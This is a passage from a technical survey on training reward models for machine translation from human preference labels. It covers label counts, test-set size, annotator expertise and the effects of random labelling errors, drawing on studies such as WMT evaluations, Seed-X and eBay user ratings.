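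After reinforcement learning, Seed-X's average xCOMET score rose from 89.05 to 90.81. The human labels may account for only part of this gain. For languages without preference data, the developers used a reward that needs no labels. The system translates a text into another language and back, and the reward is the similarity between the result and the original. A version of Seed-X trained with this round-trip reward reached 89.96, about half of the full gain. The largest improvements were in translation out of Chinese (2.6 points) and between languages other than Chinese and English (2.5 points). Many of these directions had no human labels, so either the reward model worked beyond the languages in its training pairs or the round-trip reward produced much of the improvement.

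Sun, Yao and colleagues (2024) varied the number of labels directly in *PMMT*. They wanted translations of customer service chats to sound polite. In Chinese, for example, sellers call customers "亲", which literally means "kiss" but should become "dear" in English. Human translators provided some of the preference labels, and GPT-4 provided others by following written rules on correctness, politeness and special cases.

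Sun and colleagues trained reward models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters on 1,000 to 100,000 entries in English and Spanish. Accuracy followed a similar trend for all three sizes and hardly improved between 5,000 and 20,000 entries. They chose 10,000 entries and the 13-billion-parameter model as a compromise between cost and accuracy.

Under the square-root rule, going from 5,000 to 20,000 comparisons would halve the bound on the error in the scores. Accuracy doesn't necessarily improve too, because more precise scores make no difference for pairs the model already ranks correctly. The remaining mistakes may also come from inconsistent labels or from distinctions the model can't make.

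The plateau is hard to apply to general translation quality. In Spanish, a single word distinguishes *¿Podría...?* from the less formal *¿Puede...?*, and GPT-4 can consistently apply a rule based on that difference. A model may learn the rule from a few thousand examples and still need many more to recognise subtle mistranslations.

Sun and colleagues used the reward model to pick the best of several candidate translations, then trained small translation systems on the results. On their own test data, a system with 418 million parameters scored 0.90 on COMET, compared with 0.81 for M2M, an older system of the same size. On FLORES-200, which is not drawn from e-commerce, it scored 0.75 against M2M's 0.83. The new system's training text was e-commerce chat, so the reward model may not be the only cause of either difference. Still, the results show why 10,000 labels can be enough for one domain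 but provide little information about another.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | Labels | Starting model | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kreutzer and colleagues | 800 translations, each rated by about 16 students | Small network with pretrained word vectors | 1.1 BLEU points gained after reinforcement learning |
| Sun and colleagues | 10,000 preference entries from GPT-4 and human translators | 13-billion-parameter language model | Little gain in accuracy from 5,000 to 20,000 entries |
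| *Seed-X* | 20,000 human preference pairs | Seed-X, 7 billion parameters | 1.8 xCOMET points gained after reinforcement learning, perhaps half of it from the labels |
| Zhu and colleagues | 22,000 translations, each rated by two professionals | VicunaMT, 7 billion parameters | 1.75 COMET points gained, with no separate reward model |
| *Remedy-R* | 60,000 pairs made from professional MQM scores | Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | 73.4% average accuracy on WMT 2022 |
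| Tan and Monz | WMT ratings from 2017 to 2020 | Gemma 2, 9 billion parameters | 75.1% average accuracy on WMT 2022 |

The studies in the table measure outcomes differently, so their results can't be combined into a curve of quality against the number of labels. The label counts are also hard to compare, because the studies differ in how many ratings they collected per translation. The students in the smallest study gave about 12,800 ratings, excluding repeated items. That is more than a quarter of the number in MAPLE, but they covered 800 translations, compared with MAPLE's 22,000. Whether repeated judgements are more useful than new pairs depends on how noisy each judgement is.

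The training method also affects how much a system gains from its labels, so a disappointing result does not always mean that there were too few. *Tower+* (2025) describes a translation model that learned partly from professional linguists, who either corrected its predecessors' translations or chose between them. Each correction gives a preference pair in which the corrected version is preferred to the original. With DPO, translation quality improved little or not at all over the earlier fine-tuned model, whereas a variant called weighted preference optimisation did better. Similarly, the penalty on extreme scores raised ReMedy's accuracy by 7 points, more than switching from the smallest to the largest pretrained model did.

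Based on these cases, a rough starting point for a new project is several thousand preference pairs in one language pair and domain, with a reward model built on a strong multilingual model. A few hundred may be enough to adapt a model already trained on WMT judgements, but none of the studies in the table tested this.

### How large the test set should be

A project also needs labelled pairs for testing, and a small one can easily set aside too few. Suppose a developer wants to show that a reward model does better than guessing, which gets 50% of pairs right. The usual standard allows a 5% chance that a model that only guesses appears different from chance, and requires an 80% chance of detecting a model that really is better. If the model's true accuracy is p, the number of test pairs is about:

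n = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p × (1 − p)))² ÷ (p − 0.5)²

| True accuracy | Test pairs needed |
|---|---|
| 52% | 4,900 |
| 55% | 780 |
| 60% | 195 |
| 65% | 85 |
| 70% | 47 |

Reward models can have an accuracy close to 55% when the translations being compared are similar in quality, and such a model may still be useful. A test set of 200 pairs would usually be too small to show that it does better than chance.

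A sample of checked labels can show that the labels beat chance and still leave their error rate uncertain. In *Cross-Preference Learning for Sentence-Level and Context-Aware Machine Translation*, annotators checked 200 English–Spanish pairs that automatic metrics had labelled. They agreed with the metrics on 112 pairs, disagreed on 66 and found 22 tied. Excluding ties, the metrics were right 63% of the time, clearly better than chance. But the 95% confidence interval runs from 56% to 70%, so the metrics' error rate on such pairs could be anywhere from 30% to 44%, a wide range for a developer deciding whether to train on these labels.

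Comparing two reward models takes even more pairs, because only the pairs that exactly one model ranks correctly help distinguish them. If 20% of pairs are like this, detecting a true difference of 5 percentage points takes about 630 test pairs, and detecting a difference of 2 points takes about 3,900. Many of the improvements researchers report for translation metrics are smaller than 2 points, so a few hundred test pairs are too few to choose between similar models.

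These calculations assume that the pairs are independent, but pairs from the same ranking are not. If each ranking gives m pairs, and the correlation between the model's successes on them is c, the number of pairs needed grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1) × c. A five-way ranking gives ten pairs, so with a correlation of 0.2 the factor is 2.8, and detecting an accuracy of 55% would take about 2,200 pairs, or 220 rankings. Yang and colleagues tested GRRM on 512 held-out samples, each with two to four translations of one source. At an accuracy of 70%, 512 independent pairs would give a margin of error of 4 points. But the labels came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, as in training, so even a precise result would measure only agreement with Gemini. To measure agreement with people, they also tested on WMT data with professional ratings.

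Wrong labels in the test set also raise the number of test pairs needed. If a model orders 60% of pairs correctly but a random 20% of the test labels are wrong, its measured accuracy is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 56%. Showing that this beats chance takes about 540 pairs, instead of the 195 needed with correct labels. Having several people judge each test pair can therefore make sense even if each training pair gets only one judgement.

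With only 1,000 labelled pairs, setting aside 780 for testing would leave too few for training. In cross-validation, the developer instead divides the pairs into five groups, trains a model on four and tests it on the fifth, and repeats this until each group has been the test set. All 1,000 pairs are then used for testing, although each model trains on only 800. All translations of the same source text have to stay in the same group.

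The developer can use the same groups to plot a learning curve for the project, training on 200, 400 and 800 pairs several times each, with different random selections. If accuracy is still rising between 400 and 800 pairs, more labels of the same kind will probably help. If it has levelled off, a different pretrained model or more varied translations may help more. Small gains in accuracy are hard to detect, since an accuracy of 65% on 1,000 pairs has a margin of error of 3 points. The Bradley–Terry loss on the held-out pairs is often more sensitive to them.

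## How much linguistic expertise annotators need

Judging a translation can draw on fluency in the target language, command of the source language, training as a translator and knowledge of the subject. Few annotators have all four, and those who do charge more. A project with a small budget has to decide which of these skills its annotators need.

### What each kind of competence adds

A fluent reader of the target language notices bad grammar and awkward phrasing, but can miss a mistranslation that reads well. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (Popov, Negodin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in its instructions to annotators. The English text describes three wires: "an actual input, its inverted counterpart and sign of the input". In the Russian translation, the third wire is *сигнал на входе*, "the signal at the input". The phrase is natural Russian and sounds technical,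 so someone who reads only Russian would probably miss the error. Anyone who also reads the English can see that the translation has "signal" where the source has "sign".

Annotators benefit from knowing the subject when a translation seems faithful but is too vague or uses the wrong term. The fluid in "Drain the fluid from the FRONT differential" is gear oil, but one Russian translation used a word that can mean any liquid. A bilingual annotator who has never serviced a car might see nothing wrong.

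Translation training helps an annotator tell an error from a reasonable choice. One English passage uses "gene-environment interaction" twice, and the Russian version drops the repetition. Popov and colleagues told their annotators to accept the cut, because the second mention adds nothing and would sound clumsy in Russian. Someone who checks a translation word by word might mark the cut as an omission error.

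Annotators who don't know the source language can work from a reference translation instead. Knowles and Lo note that WMT evaluated nearly every language pair this way in 2018. But mistakes in the reference can lead to wrong labels. Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018), in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, found many mistakes in the human translations of a Chinese–English test set. In a sentence about a loft makeover in Los Angeles, the human translation left out the word "loft", but Microsoft's system included it. An annotator who compared the two without reading the Chinese could have counted the correct word as an error.

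### Crowd workers and professionals in 2020

Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, tested how much the results of WMT 2020 would change with professional translators as annotators. They took ten sets of translations for English–German (1,418 segments) and ten for Chinese–English (2,000 segments). Humans produced three of the English–German sets and two of the Chinese–English sets, and machines produced the rest.

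For each language pair, six professionals marked errors using MQM. Six other professionals and a larger group of crowd workers scored the same translations from 0 to 6. All were native speakers of the target language. Professionals gave each segment three judgements under each method, but crowd workers gave it only one.

The table shows how many pairs of systems each group's average scores rank in the same order as the professional MQM scores. The systems include the human translations.

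| | English–German | Chinese–English |
|---|---|---|
| Professionals, 0–6 scale | 44 of 45 | 44 of 45 |
| Crowd workers, 0–6 scale | 41 of 45 | 27 of 45 |
| Original WMT ratings | 29 of 45 | 18 of 36 |

The first two rows give the fairest comparison, because both groups read the source and used the same scale. The crowd workers came close to the professionals for English–German, but did only slightly better than guessing for Chinese–English. Their average scores for the ten Chinese–English systems ranged from 4.83 to 5.11, so they barely distinguished between many of the systems.

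The original WMT ratings did worse, even for English–German, where the raters were researchers and translators. WMT collected fewer than one rating for every two English–German segments and rated different documents for different systems. For Chinese–English, its crowd workers compared the output with a reference translation. These differences in method probably explain part of why WMT ranked a Chinese–English human translation last of nine, while the professionals ranked it above every machine translation.

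Freitag and colleagues also conclude that crowd workers prefer literal translations, which are easier to check. Linguists had produced one of the English–German human translations by rewording an existing translation as much as possible. Both groups of professionals ranked it third, above every machine translation, while the crowd workers ranked it fifth. WMT ranked it last, so the preference may not be limited to crowd workers.

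Knowing the source language well matters because the most serious errors tend to be errors in meaning. In Chinese–English, the professionals classed 69% of accuracy errors as major, compared with 11% of fluency errors. Someone who can't read the source can find most fluency errors but may miss many accuracy errors.

Almost all the automatic metrics in that year's evaluation matched the professional ranking of systems better than WMT's human ratings did. A developer whose human labels were only as good as WMT's might have done better to use an existing metric.

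### Translators and bilingual researchers

Toral and colleagues tested Microsoft's 2018 claim that its Chinese–English system translated news as well as people. Microsoft's evaluation had used bilingual crowd workers. Toral and colleagues recruited two professional translators and three bilingual researchers in language technology, who ranked three translations of each sentence side by side. The table shows the TrueSkill scores for sentences originally written in Chinese, and the agreement within each group.

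| | Professional translators | Bilingual researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Human translation | 2.25 | 1.32 |
| Microsoft | 1.20 | 0.94 |
| Google Translate | −3.46 | −2.27 |
| Agreement (kappa) | 0.254 | 0.130 |

Both groups ranked Google Translate far below the human translation and Microsoft's, but only the professionals showed a statistically significant preference for the human translation over Microsoft's. The professionals also agreed with each other more on the 18 documents that everyone completed. On all 49 documents, excluding the researcher who stopped early, the agreement figures were 0.265 and 0.196.

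Training in translation may not explain the difference. One of the professionals was a native English speaker, and all three researchers were native Chinese speakers, so the professionals may have been better judges of English. The study also had only five people, so one unusual annotator could have had a large effect.

### Annotator studies of stronger systems

In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, Popov and colleagues compared three groups of annotators on English–Russian translations from WMT 2024: WMT's own annotators, native Russian speakers who had passed a test of advanced English but didn't need translation experience, and 13 professional translators. The comparison used 497 segments, each with a human translation and the output of the seven best machine systems.

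| | WMT annotators | Screened bilinguals | Professionals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time per translation | 34 seconds | 2.5 minutes | 6.3 minutes |
| Errors marked per translation | 0.65 | 3.34 | 4.66 |
| Share of the professionals' errors also marked | 21% | 52% | – |
| Pairs of systems in the professionals' order | 25 of 28 | 25 of 28 | – |

The WMT annotators marked about a seventh as many errors as the professionals, yet their average scores out of 100 ranked nearly all the systems in the same order. Mistakes in judging single translations partly average out when scores are averaged by system, but they remain in the pairs that train a reward model. Even at the system level, the WMT scores separated the eight systems into only two statistically distinct groups, compared with six for the bilinguals and seven for the professionals.

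The groups differed in more than expertise. The professionals took longer and filled in a more detailed form, and the wording of the scale accounts for at least one apparent disagreement. The bilinguals scored Claude 3.5 above the human translation, while the professionals scored it below. But the bilinguals' scale mainly measured how much of the meaning survived, and the professionals' score averaged accuracy and fluency. On accuracy alone, the professionals also scored Claude higher, by 82.4 to 80.8.

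In *Beyond Prompts*, Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026) ran a test closer to labelling preference pairs. They took 300 English texts from WMT 2024 and 2025, each with two Russian translations, prioritising texts whose translations differed subtly. They used two professionals' annotations as the standard. The table shows how often other annotators' error markings favoured the same translation as the professionals' did, and how many of the major errors those annotators found.

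| | Same translation preferred | Major errors found | Cost per 10,000 translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another professional | 75.3% | 65.3% | $48,920 |
| Bilingual, two translations at a time | 68.0% | 55.7% | $6,500 |
| Bilingual, one translation at a time | 65.0% | 49.8% | $6,865 |
| WMT annotator | 42.7% | 26.6% | – |

The professional agreed with the standard more often than the bilinguals did, but cost over seven times as much. With 300 pairs, each percentage in the first column has a margin of error of about 5 points, so the true gap between the professional and the bilinguals could be small. The professional's preference differed from the standard about a quarter of the time. The WMT figure is below 50% probably because those annotators marked so few errors that many pairs tied.

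Agreement is also low in other recent WMT data. In three language pairs from 2025, two annotators' markings favoured the same translation only 41% to 48% of the time. Agreement was 61% and 69% in two language pairs from 2023, when professionals used MQM. Annotator quality may account for only part of the difference, because the newer systems are better and harder to tell apart, and ties may again lower the figures.

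More careful annotation would be expensive for WMT. The professionals in *Beyond Prompts* took a median of 14 minutes per translation, about twelve times as long as WMT's English–Russian annotators in 2025. Even at the faster pace, Kocmi and colleagues couldn't afford human evaluation of every system that year, and typically chose 18 per language pair.

### When cheaper annotators are enough

One professional judgement costs as much as seven from bilinguals. If the bilinguals' mistakes were independent, a majority vote of three bilinguals would match the professional's 75% at about 40% of the cost.

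*Fast, Cheap, and Creative* (Callison-Burch, 2009) showed early on how much combining workers' votes can improve agreement with experts. Mechanical Turk workers repeated 200 five-way German–English rankings from WMT 2008, with five workers per ranking, at a total cost of $9.75. A single worker agreed with WMT's experts on 41% of pairs, compared with 33% expected by chance. Combining all five workers' rankings raised agreement to 53%.

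Callison-Burch then gave more weight to the more reliable workers, measuring reliability either by their agreement with the experts on ten test items or by their agreement with the other workers. Both methods raised the workers' agreement with the experts to about 58%, which was also how often the experts agreed with each other. Weighting helped partly because the busiest worker, who completed 190 of the nearly 1,000 tasks, did no better than chance.

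This result is only weak evidence about whether workers can match professional translators, because the "experts" were researchers who built translation systems. Workers who didn't know German could also read a reference translation. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) notes that early studies in favour of crowdsourcing used weaker systems, so their findings may not apply to better ones.

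Training and calibration can also help. In *Beyond Prompts*, the bilinguals received the same training materials as the professionals, and all annotators discussed difficult cases together before they started. This may be one reason the bilinguals did fairly well, but the study had no untrained bilinguals for comparison.

A project also needs to test annotators for the right skill. Knowles and Lo describe a check in which WMT replaced part of a translation with words from an unrelated sentence and expected annotators to score the altered version lower. This catches annotators who don't read carefully, but someone who can't read the source may still pass. A test of source-language skills should include fluent mistranslations, such as the "signal" in the Russian example.

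Cheaper annotators are most reliable when the two translations differ greatly in quality. In Toral's study, researchers and professionals both put Google Translate last, and all three groups in *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* gave Llama 3 the lowest average score. In Freitag's study, the crowd workers and professionals agreed on the two worst Chinese–English systems and the three worst English–German ones. Bilinguals or well-chosen crowd workers could therefore label the pairs used to train a reward model to reject bad translations, but they may not be able to label the closer pairs that the model also needs.

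### Where more votes don't help

Extra votes cancel mistakes only if annotators make different ones. Five people who read only Russian would probably all accept the "signal" in the wiring example. Similarly, averaging more judgements from people who prefer literal translations only measures that preference more precisely.

Popov and colleagues had the bilinguals annotate the whole WMT 2024 sample twice more. Averaging the three scores for each translation made the results more stable, but the bilinguals' ranking agreed with the professionals' on only one more pair of systems. Both remaining disagreements involved the human translation, which the professionals had scored on fluency as well as accuracy, so adding more annotators using the same scale wouldn't have resolved them.

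Non-experts struggle most with small differences between translations, such as those between the human and Microsoft translations in Toral's study. For specialist and literary texts, the evidence comes more from examples than experiments. The gear oil case suggests that subject knowledge can matter more than a translation degree. Literary translators often depart from the source's wording, and untrained annotators might penalise them for it, as crowd workers ranked the reworded German translation low.

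### Does expertise change the reward model?

The annotator studies above all measure label quality or system rankings. To measure the effect on a reward model, researchers would have to train the same model on expert and non-expert labels for the same translations, then test both versions on new pairs labelled by professionals. None of them did this, so they don't show how much better a reward model trained on expert labels would be.

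Such a test could use the professionals' annotations of the WMT 2024 sample and WMT's own, both of which are public. Eight translations for each of 497 segments would give up to 13,916 pairs, fewer once ties are left out.

Annotators' expertise may affect reward models less than it affects the labels themselves, because a model trained on many annotators' judgements can average out some of their individual mistakes. COMET-22-DA learned from DA scores, many of which came from crowd workers and researchers, yet it put 83% of system pairs in the same order as professional MQM scores. But this result doesn't show how well the same model would have done with professional labels.

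The closest thing to a direct test is an experiment in *Beyond Prompts*, where Popov and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 a few annotated translations as examples before it marked errors in new ones. They scored its markings with F1, which combines the share of professionally marked errors that it found with the share of its markings that were correct. Examples from WMT annotators lowered F1 from 39.3 to 37.0. Examples from a single professional made little difference, and only examples that several professionals had agreed on improved F1 consistently.

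The source of the examples mattered much less when GPT-5.2 had to choose the more accurate of two translations. It chose correctly 60.3% of the time without examples, and between 63.4% and 64.5% with examples from any of the three sources. A reward model also has to choose between translations, so labels from less expert annotators might be good enough to train one. However, thousands of training pairs can change a model far more than a few examples in a prompt, and could teach it the annotators' shared mistakes.

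Training on professional labels also requires some tolerance for disagreement. In *MERIT*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict experts' scores out of 100. The model received full reward for matching the expert's score exactly and half for coming within 10 points.

A developer can also combine labels from different groups. *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (2025) describes a Google metric trained on both DA ratings and professional MQM scores. WMT has MQM scores for only seven language pairs. In a smaller project, screened bilinguals could label most of the training pairs, and professionals could label the test set and any pairs the bilinguals disagree on. The professionals should label the test set first, because a reward model that has learned the bilinguals' mistakes would look accurate if bilinguals had labelled the test pairs too.

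## What random labelling errors do to the learned reward

Annotators misread sources, click the wrong button and sometimes guess. If these errors favour no particular kind of translation, the learned scores tend to keep the right order, but the differences between them shrink and the reward model needs more labels to learn the same preferences. Many errors can do little harm in a large dataset, but a model trained on only a few hundred labels may learn to reproduce them.

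### How errors shrink the score differences

Suppose careful annotators would prefer translation A to translation B with probability p, and a slip reverses each label with probability e. A label favours A if the annotator prefers A and doesn't slip, or prefers B and does:

observed rate = (1 − e) × p + e × (1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e) × p

If the true preference rate p is 0.9 and the labelling error rate e is 0.2, the observed rate is 0.74. In the Bradley–Terry model the score difference equals ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), so a reward model that fits these labels learns a difference of 1.05 instead of 2.20. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels* (Qu, Li and Yuan, 2026) derives the same kind of shift for DPO. The table shows the effect of a 20% error rate on four pairs.

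| True preference for A | Observed preference | True score difference | Learned score difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 56% | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| 75% | 65% | 1.10 | 0.62 |
| 90% | 74% | 2.20 | 1.05 |
| 99% | 79% | 4.60 | 1.35 |

A stays ahead in every row, as it would at any error rate below 50%. This assumes that errors are equally likely in both directions. If annotators wrongly reject A 30% of the time but wrongly reject B only 10% of the time, a true preference of 60% for A becomes 46%, so B looks better, and collecting more labels doesn't correct this consistent bias.

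Random labelling errors shrink large reward differences most. With 20% errors, the better translation is expected to win at most 80% of comparisons, so the labels for a pair can't imply a difference above ln 4, or 1.39. The implied differences also stop adding up. If A leads B by 2.20 and B leads C by 2.20, then A should lead C by about 4.4. The noisy labels instead imply leads of 1.05, 1.05 and 1.34. A model that gives each translation one score can't match all three, because the first two add up to 2.10, so the scores it learns depend on which pairs the annotators compared.

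Smaller differences between rewards don't matter to a developer who only ranks candidate translations. They matter in reinforcement learning if training also penalises moving away from the original system, because halving the reward has the same effect as doubling the penalty. If the differences all shrink by the same factor, GRPO undoes this by dividing by the standard deviation before any penalty applies.

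### What errors cost in labels

When two translations are close in quality, labelling errors make the preference between them harder to detect. If the true preference rate is 0.5 + d and a fraction e of labels are flipped at random, the observed rate is 0.5 + (1 − 2e) × d, while the random variation in the share of votes stays almost the same. That variation falls with the square root of the number of labels, so detecting the preference takes about 1 ÷ (1 − 2e)² times as many labels. This is 2.8 times as many at a 20% error rate and 6.3 times as many at 30%. The increase is larger for clearer pairs, though they need few labels to begin with. For a pair with a true rate of 0.9, a 20% error rate multiplies the number by 5.9.

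The factor (1 − 2e)² equals Krippendorff's alpha if every pair has a right answer, annotators choose each side about half the time, and their errors are independent. Two annotators then disagree with probability 2e(1 − e), compared with 0.5 by chance, so alpha is 1 − 2e(1 − e)/0.5 = (1 − 2e)². The students who ranked translations for Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler had an alpha of 0.24. On these assumptions, their labels had an error rate of about 26%, and each was worth roughly a quarter of a correct label.

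### Three votes on one pair or one vote on each of three pairs

A developer who can afford three judgements could buy three votes on one pair or one vote on each of three pairs. With a 20% error rate, the majority of three votes is wrong if two or three annotators slip:

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104

The majority label is therefore wrong 10.4% of the time, about half as often as a single vote. For close pairs, a majority label is worth (1 − 2 × 0.104)², or 0.63, of a correct label, whereas three single votes on different pairs are together worth 3 × 0.36 = 1.08 correct labels. Keeping the vote counts, so that a 3–0 result weighs more than 2–1, raises the value of the repeated votes only to 0.66.

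| Error rate per vote | Labels needed, compared with no errors | Error rate of a three-vote majority | Value of three new pairs, compared with one majority label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6 times | 2.8% | 2.2 times |
| 20% | 2.8 times | 10.4% | 1.7 times |
| 30% | 6.3 times | 21.6% | 1.5 times |
| 40% | 25 times | 35.2% | 1.4 times |

New pairs are the better choice at every error rate, though their advantage shrinks as errors become more common. They also cover more vocabulary and more kinds of translation mistake, a benefit the calculation leaves out. The calculation assumes that labelling errors are independent, that the model can combine what it learns from different pairs, and that a new pair costs nothing beyond the judgement.

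The last assumption often fails in a specialist domain, where someone may have to find suitable source texts or get permission to use them. If preparing a new pair costs more than about 1.7 times as much as judging it, the money is better spent on three votes per pair when the error rate is 20%. A project with only a hundred source texts will also run out of new texts, and further translation pairs from the same texts overlap with those it already has.

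Labelling the same pair more than once is more valuable in a test set than in training data. If 20% of the test labels are wrong, even a perfect reward model would score only 80%, however many pairs the test has. If each label were instead the majority of three such votes, the model would score 89.6%.

A project also needs some pairs labelled more than once to estimate its error rate. On the same assumptions, two annotators with a 20% error rate agree on 68% of pairs, so 68% agreement on a repeated sample suggests a 20% error rate. Checking individual annotators takes more repeats. On 50 pairs with trusted labels, an annotator's measured error rate has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, which is enough to identify someone who is guessing but not to distinguish a good annotator from an average one.

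### Errors on close pairs

Real labelling errors are unevenly spread across translation pairs. Kreutzer and colleagues report that the students in the 2018 study found it hardest to choose between two translations when they were similar and both contained errors. In their 2020 overview, Kreutzer and colleagues add that a reliable choice may be impossible when two outputs differ by only a few words.

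An average error rate can therefore be misleading. If half the pairs are clear, with 5% errors, and half are close, with 35% errors, the average is 20%. An error rate of 20% would mean collecting 2.8 times as many labels as would be needed without errors, but the close pairs need 11 times as many. These are also the pairs from which a model learns to choose the best of several good translations.

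Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *PORT*, compare two kinds of simulated error. One gives every label the same chance of being reversed. The other makes errors more likely on close pairs by multiplying the true score difference by a constant before drawing a label from the Bradley–Terry formula. If the constant is 0.5, a reward model learns differences half their true size. This distorts the scores less than uniform errors do, because every difference shrinks by the same factor, so the A–C difference still equals the A–B difference plus the B–C difference for any three translations A, B and C.

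Errors concentrated on close pairs are also harder to correct than uniform errors. In their test at a 40% noise level, ordinary DPO won about 53% of comparisons judged by GPT under both kinds of error. Their method raised this to 65.9% with uniform errors but only to 62.5% with concentrated ones. Studies that reverse labels at random, as most do, may therefore overstate how much a correction would help with real annotators.

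The same paper includes a small test on real labels, in which the researchers split 128 pairs of chat responses in half by how clearly a small language model already separated the preferred response from the other. A reward model's ranking matched the label on 82.8% of the clear pairs and 59.4% of the close ones. With only 64 pairs in each half, 59.4% is not clearly better than chance, and where the ranking and the label differed, the reward model may have been wrong rather than the label.

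### Memorising mistakes

Wrong labels have more influence later in training, because the slope of the Bradley–Terry loss for each pair equals the probability that the model gives to the opposite of the label. If 20 of 100 similar pairs are labelled wrongly, every pair starts with a slope of 0.5, so the slopes add up to 40 for the right labels and 10 for the wrong ones. Once the model scores the better translations 2.20 points higher, the slope is 0.1 for each right label and 0.9 for each wrong one, so the totals become 8 and 18.

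If the model has to treat all 100 pairs alike, its loss is lowest at a reward difference of 1.39, the same limit as before. But a large model can lower its loss further by learning to recognise the 20 exceptions, perhaps from a name or a number in the text. The theoretical analysis in *PORT* finds a similar turning point. For uniform errors, giving suspicious labels less weight is sure to help only once the model's average probability for the wrong order has fallen below the error rate. Before that, it removes more good information than bad.

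A reward model can memorise wrong labels more easily when the dataset is small. Among 50,000 pairs, one with a wrong label about a dropped negation will probably have many similar pairs that are labelled correctly, and any rule that fits the mistake will fail on those. Among 500 pairs, it may have none. A developer can limit the damage without knowing which labels are wrong, either by stopping training when the loss on held-out pairs begins to rise or by training only the scoring layer and leaving the language model unchanged.

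### Disagreement without error

Some disagreement reflects real differences in taste, and a single label per pair isn't enough to distinguish these from labelling errors. An observed preference rate of 74% could come from a true preference of 90% with 20% errors, 80% with 10% errors, or 74% with no errors. The correct score differences would be 2.20, 1.39 and 1.05 respectively, so any correction needs an outside estimate of the error rate.

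Asking the same person twice can help separate random errors from differences in preference. The students' rankings had an average alpha of 0.51 with their own earlier answers, compared with 0.24 between students. By the same rough formula, a random error rate of about 14% would explain the inconsistency within a person, while the disagreement between people would require 26%. Much of the 26% may therefore come from stable differences in what people prefer. Some students may have remembered their earlier answers, which would make the 14% estimate too low.

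Automatic estimates of label noise tend to mix random errors with legitimate preferences. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, used Cleanlab, a program that flags suspicious labels, on five public preference datasets. It flagged between 1.4% and 47.8% of the samples, depending on the dataset. If 47.8% of labels were random errors, each label in that dataset would be worth only 0.2% of a correct label. More likely, many of the flagged labels record a legitimate preference that the program couldn't predict.

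### Simulated ratings of translations

In a 2017 simulation, Nguyen and colleagues tested how imperfect ratings affect a translation system. They first trained systems on German–English and Chinese–English TED talks with human translations. Each system then translated about 165,000 sentences, over 95% of which were already in its training data, and received one score for each translation but no reference translation. The score was sentence-level BLEU, which the researchers distorted in three ways. They repeated every experiment five times.

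With undistorted scores, this feedback raised the average sentence BLEU by 2.8 points for German–English and 1.1 for Chinese–English. Rounding the scores to six or more grades made no difference. Even with only two grades, good and bad, the systems gained at least one point.

To simulate harsh and lenient raters, Nguyen and colleagues raised each score, on a scale from 0 to 1, to a power. Most settings kept at least 90% of the improvement. The exception was a power of 4, which simulates an extremely harsh rater and cut the Chinese–English gain by 35%. It turns a score of 0.3 into 0.008, so a mediocre translation scores almost the same as a terrible one.

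Random variation did the most harm. The researchers scaled it to the variance in Mechanical Turk workers' scores. A fifth of the human variance had no effect, but the full amount removed about 30% of the systems' gain. The systems still improved with five times the human variance.

These results are encouraging for large collections of ratings, where errors centred on the true score tend to cancel out. They are less relevant to a project with 800 ratings, where errors cancel less reliably. The simulated system also learned directly from each score, so there was no reward model that could memorise wrong labels. Each simulated rating still depended on translation quality, whereas real ratings may not.

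### Star ratings from eBay users

*Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?* (Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues, 2018) studied about 148,000 real user ratings of 69,412 product titles that eBay had translated from English into Spanish. Users could hover over a title to see the English, and they rated the translation from one to five stars without instructions. Half the titles had an average rating of five stars.

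Training on these ratings changed the system's BLEU score from 28.4 to 28.2. When the researchers assigned the ratings to titles at random, the score was also 28.2, so the real ratings were no more useful than random ones. The same training methods had worked in simulations on similar product titles, which suggests that the ratings caused the failure.

Three bilingual annotators re-rated 1,000 of the titles, and their average scores had almost no correlation with the users' scores (−0.05). For example, users gave one star to a translated title for bean seeds that the annotators rated 4.7. But the annotators hardly agreed with each other (Fleiss's kappa of 0.12), so their scores are an uncertain standard. Three other annotators checked 2,000 user ratings and accepted only 42% of them.

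The users may have been rating something else, such as the product, its picture or their experience with the seller. More ratings of this kind would not have helped, because their error rate was close to 50%, the point at which the label-flip formula requires an infinite number of labels.

Kreutzer and colleagues also trained a reward model on most of the ratings. Its predictions correlated at 0.12 with held-out star ratings, whereas the same network reached 0.88 when it learned from BLEU scores. They then used the model trained on ratings to help train the translation system. The predicted reward rose, but BLEU stayed at 28.4 and TER worsened from 57.6 to 64.3, because the reward model overrated translations with major faults.

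Training the system to copy eBay's existing translations, ignoring their star ratings, worked much better and raised BLEU to 34.5. Using only the five-star translations gave 34.4 and a random selection of the same size gave 34.2, a difference that was not statistically significant. The improvement came from training on Spanish product titles, whatever their rating.

Feedback from searches was more useful. When a shopper searched in Spanish and clicked on a translated title, the researchers rewarded the words in the title that matched the search. Training on about 160,000 such clicks gave a BLEU score of 34.5, no better than copying, but raised the share of shoppers' search words that appeared in the translated titles from 63% to 68%. People who click on a search result usually want the product, so their clicks give definite information about at least some of the words.

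### Correcting the loss

A developer who can estimate the error rate can build it into training. The simplest way is to soften every label, setting the target probability to 0.8 instead of 1 if 20% of labels are wrong. Like soft labels based on several votes, this keeps the score differences from growing without limit, which discourages memorising. But it adds to the shrinkage caused by label errors. In the earlier example, applying the flip formula again to the observed rate of 0.74 gives 0.64, which reduces the learned difference from 1.05 to 0.59.

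A noise-corrected loss is meant to restore the original differences:

corrected loss = ((1 − e) × loss for the label − e × loss for the opposite label) ÷ (1 − 2e)

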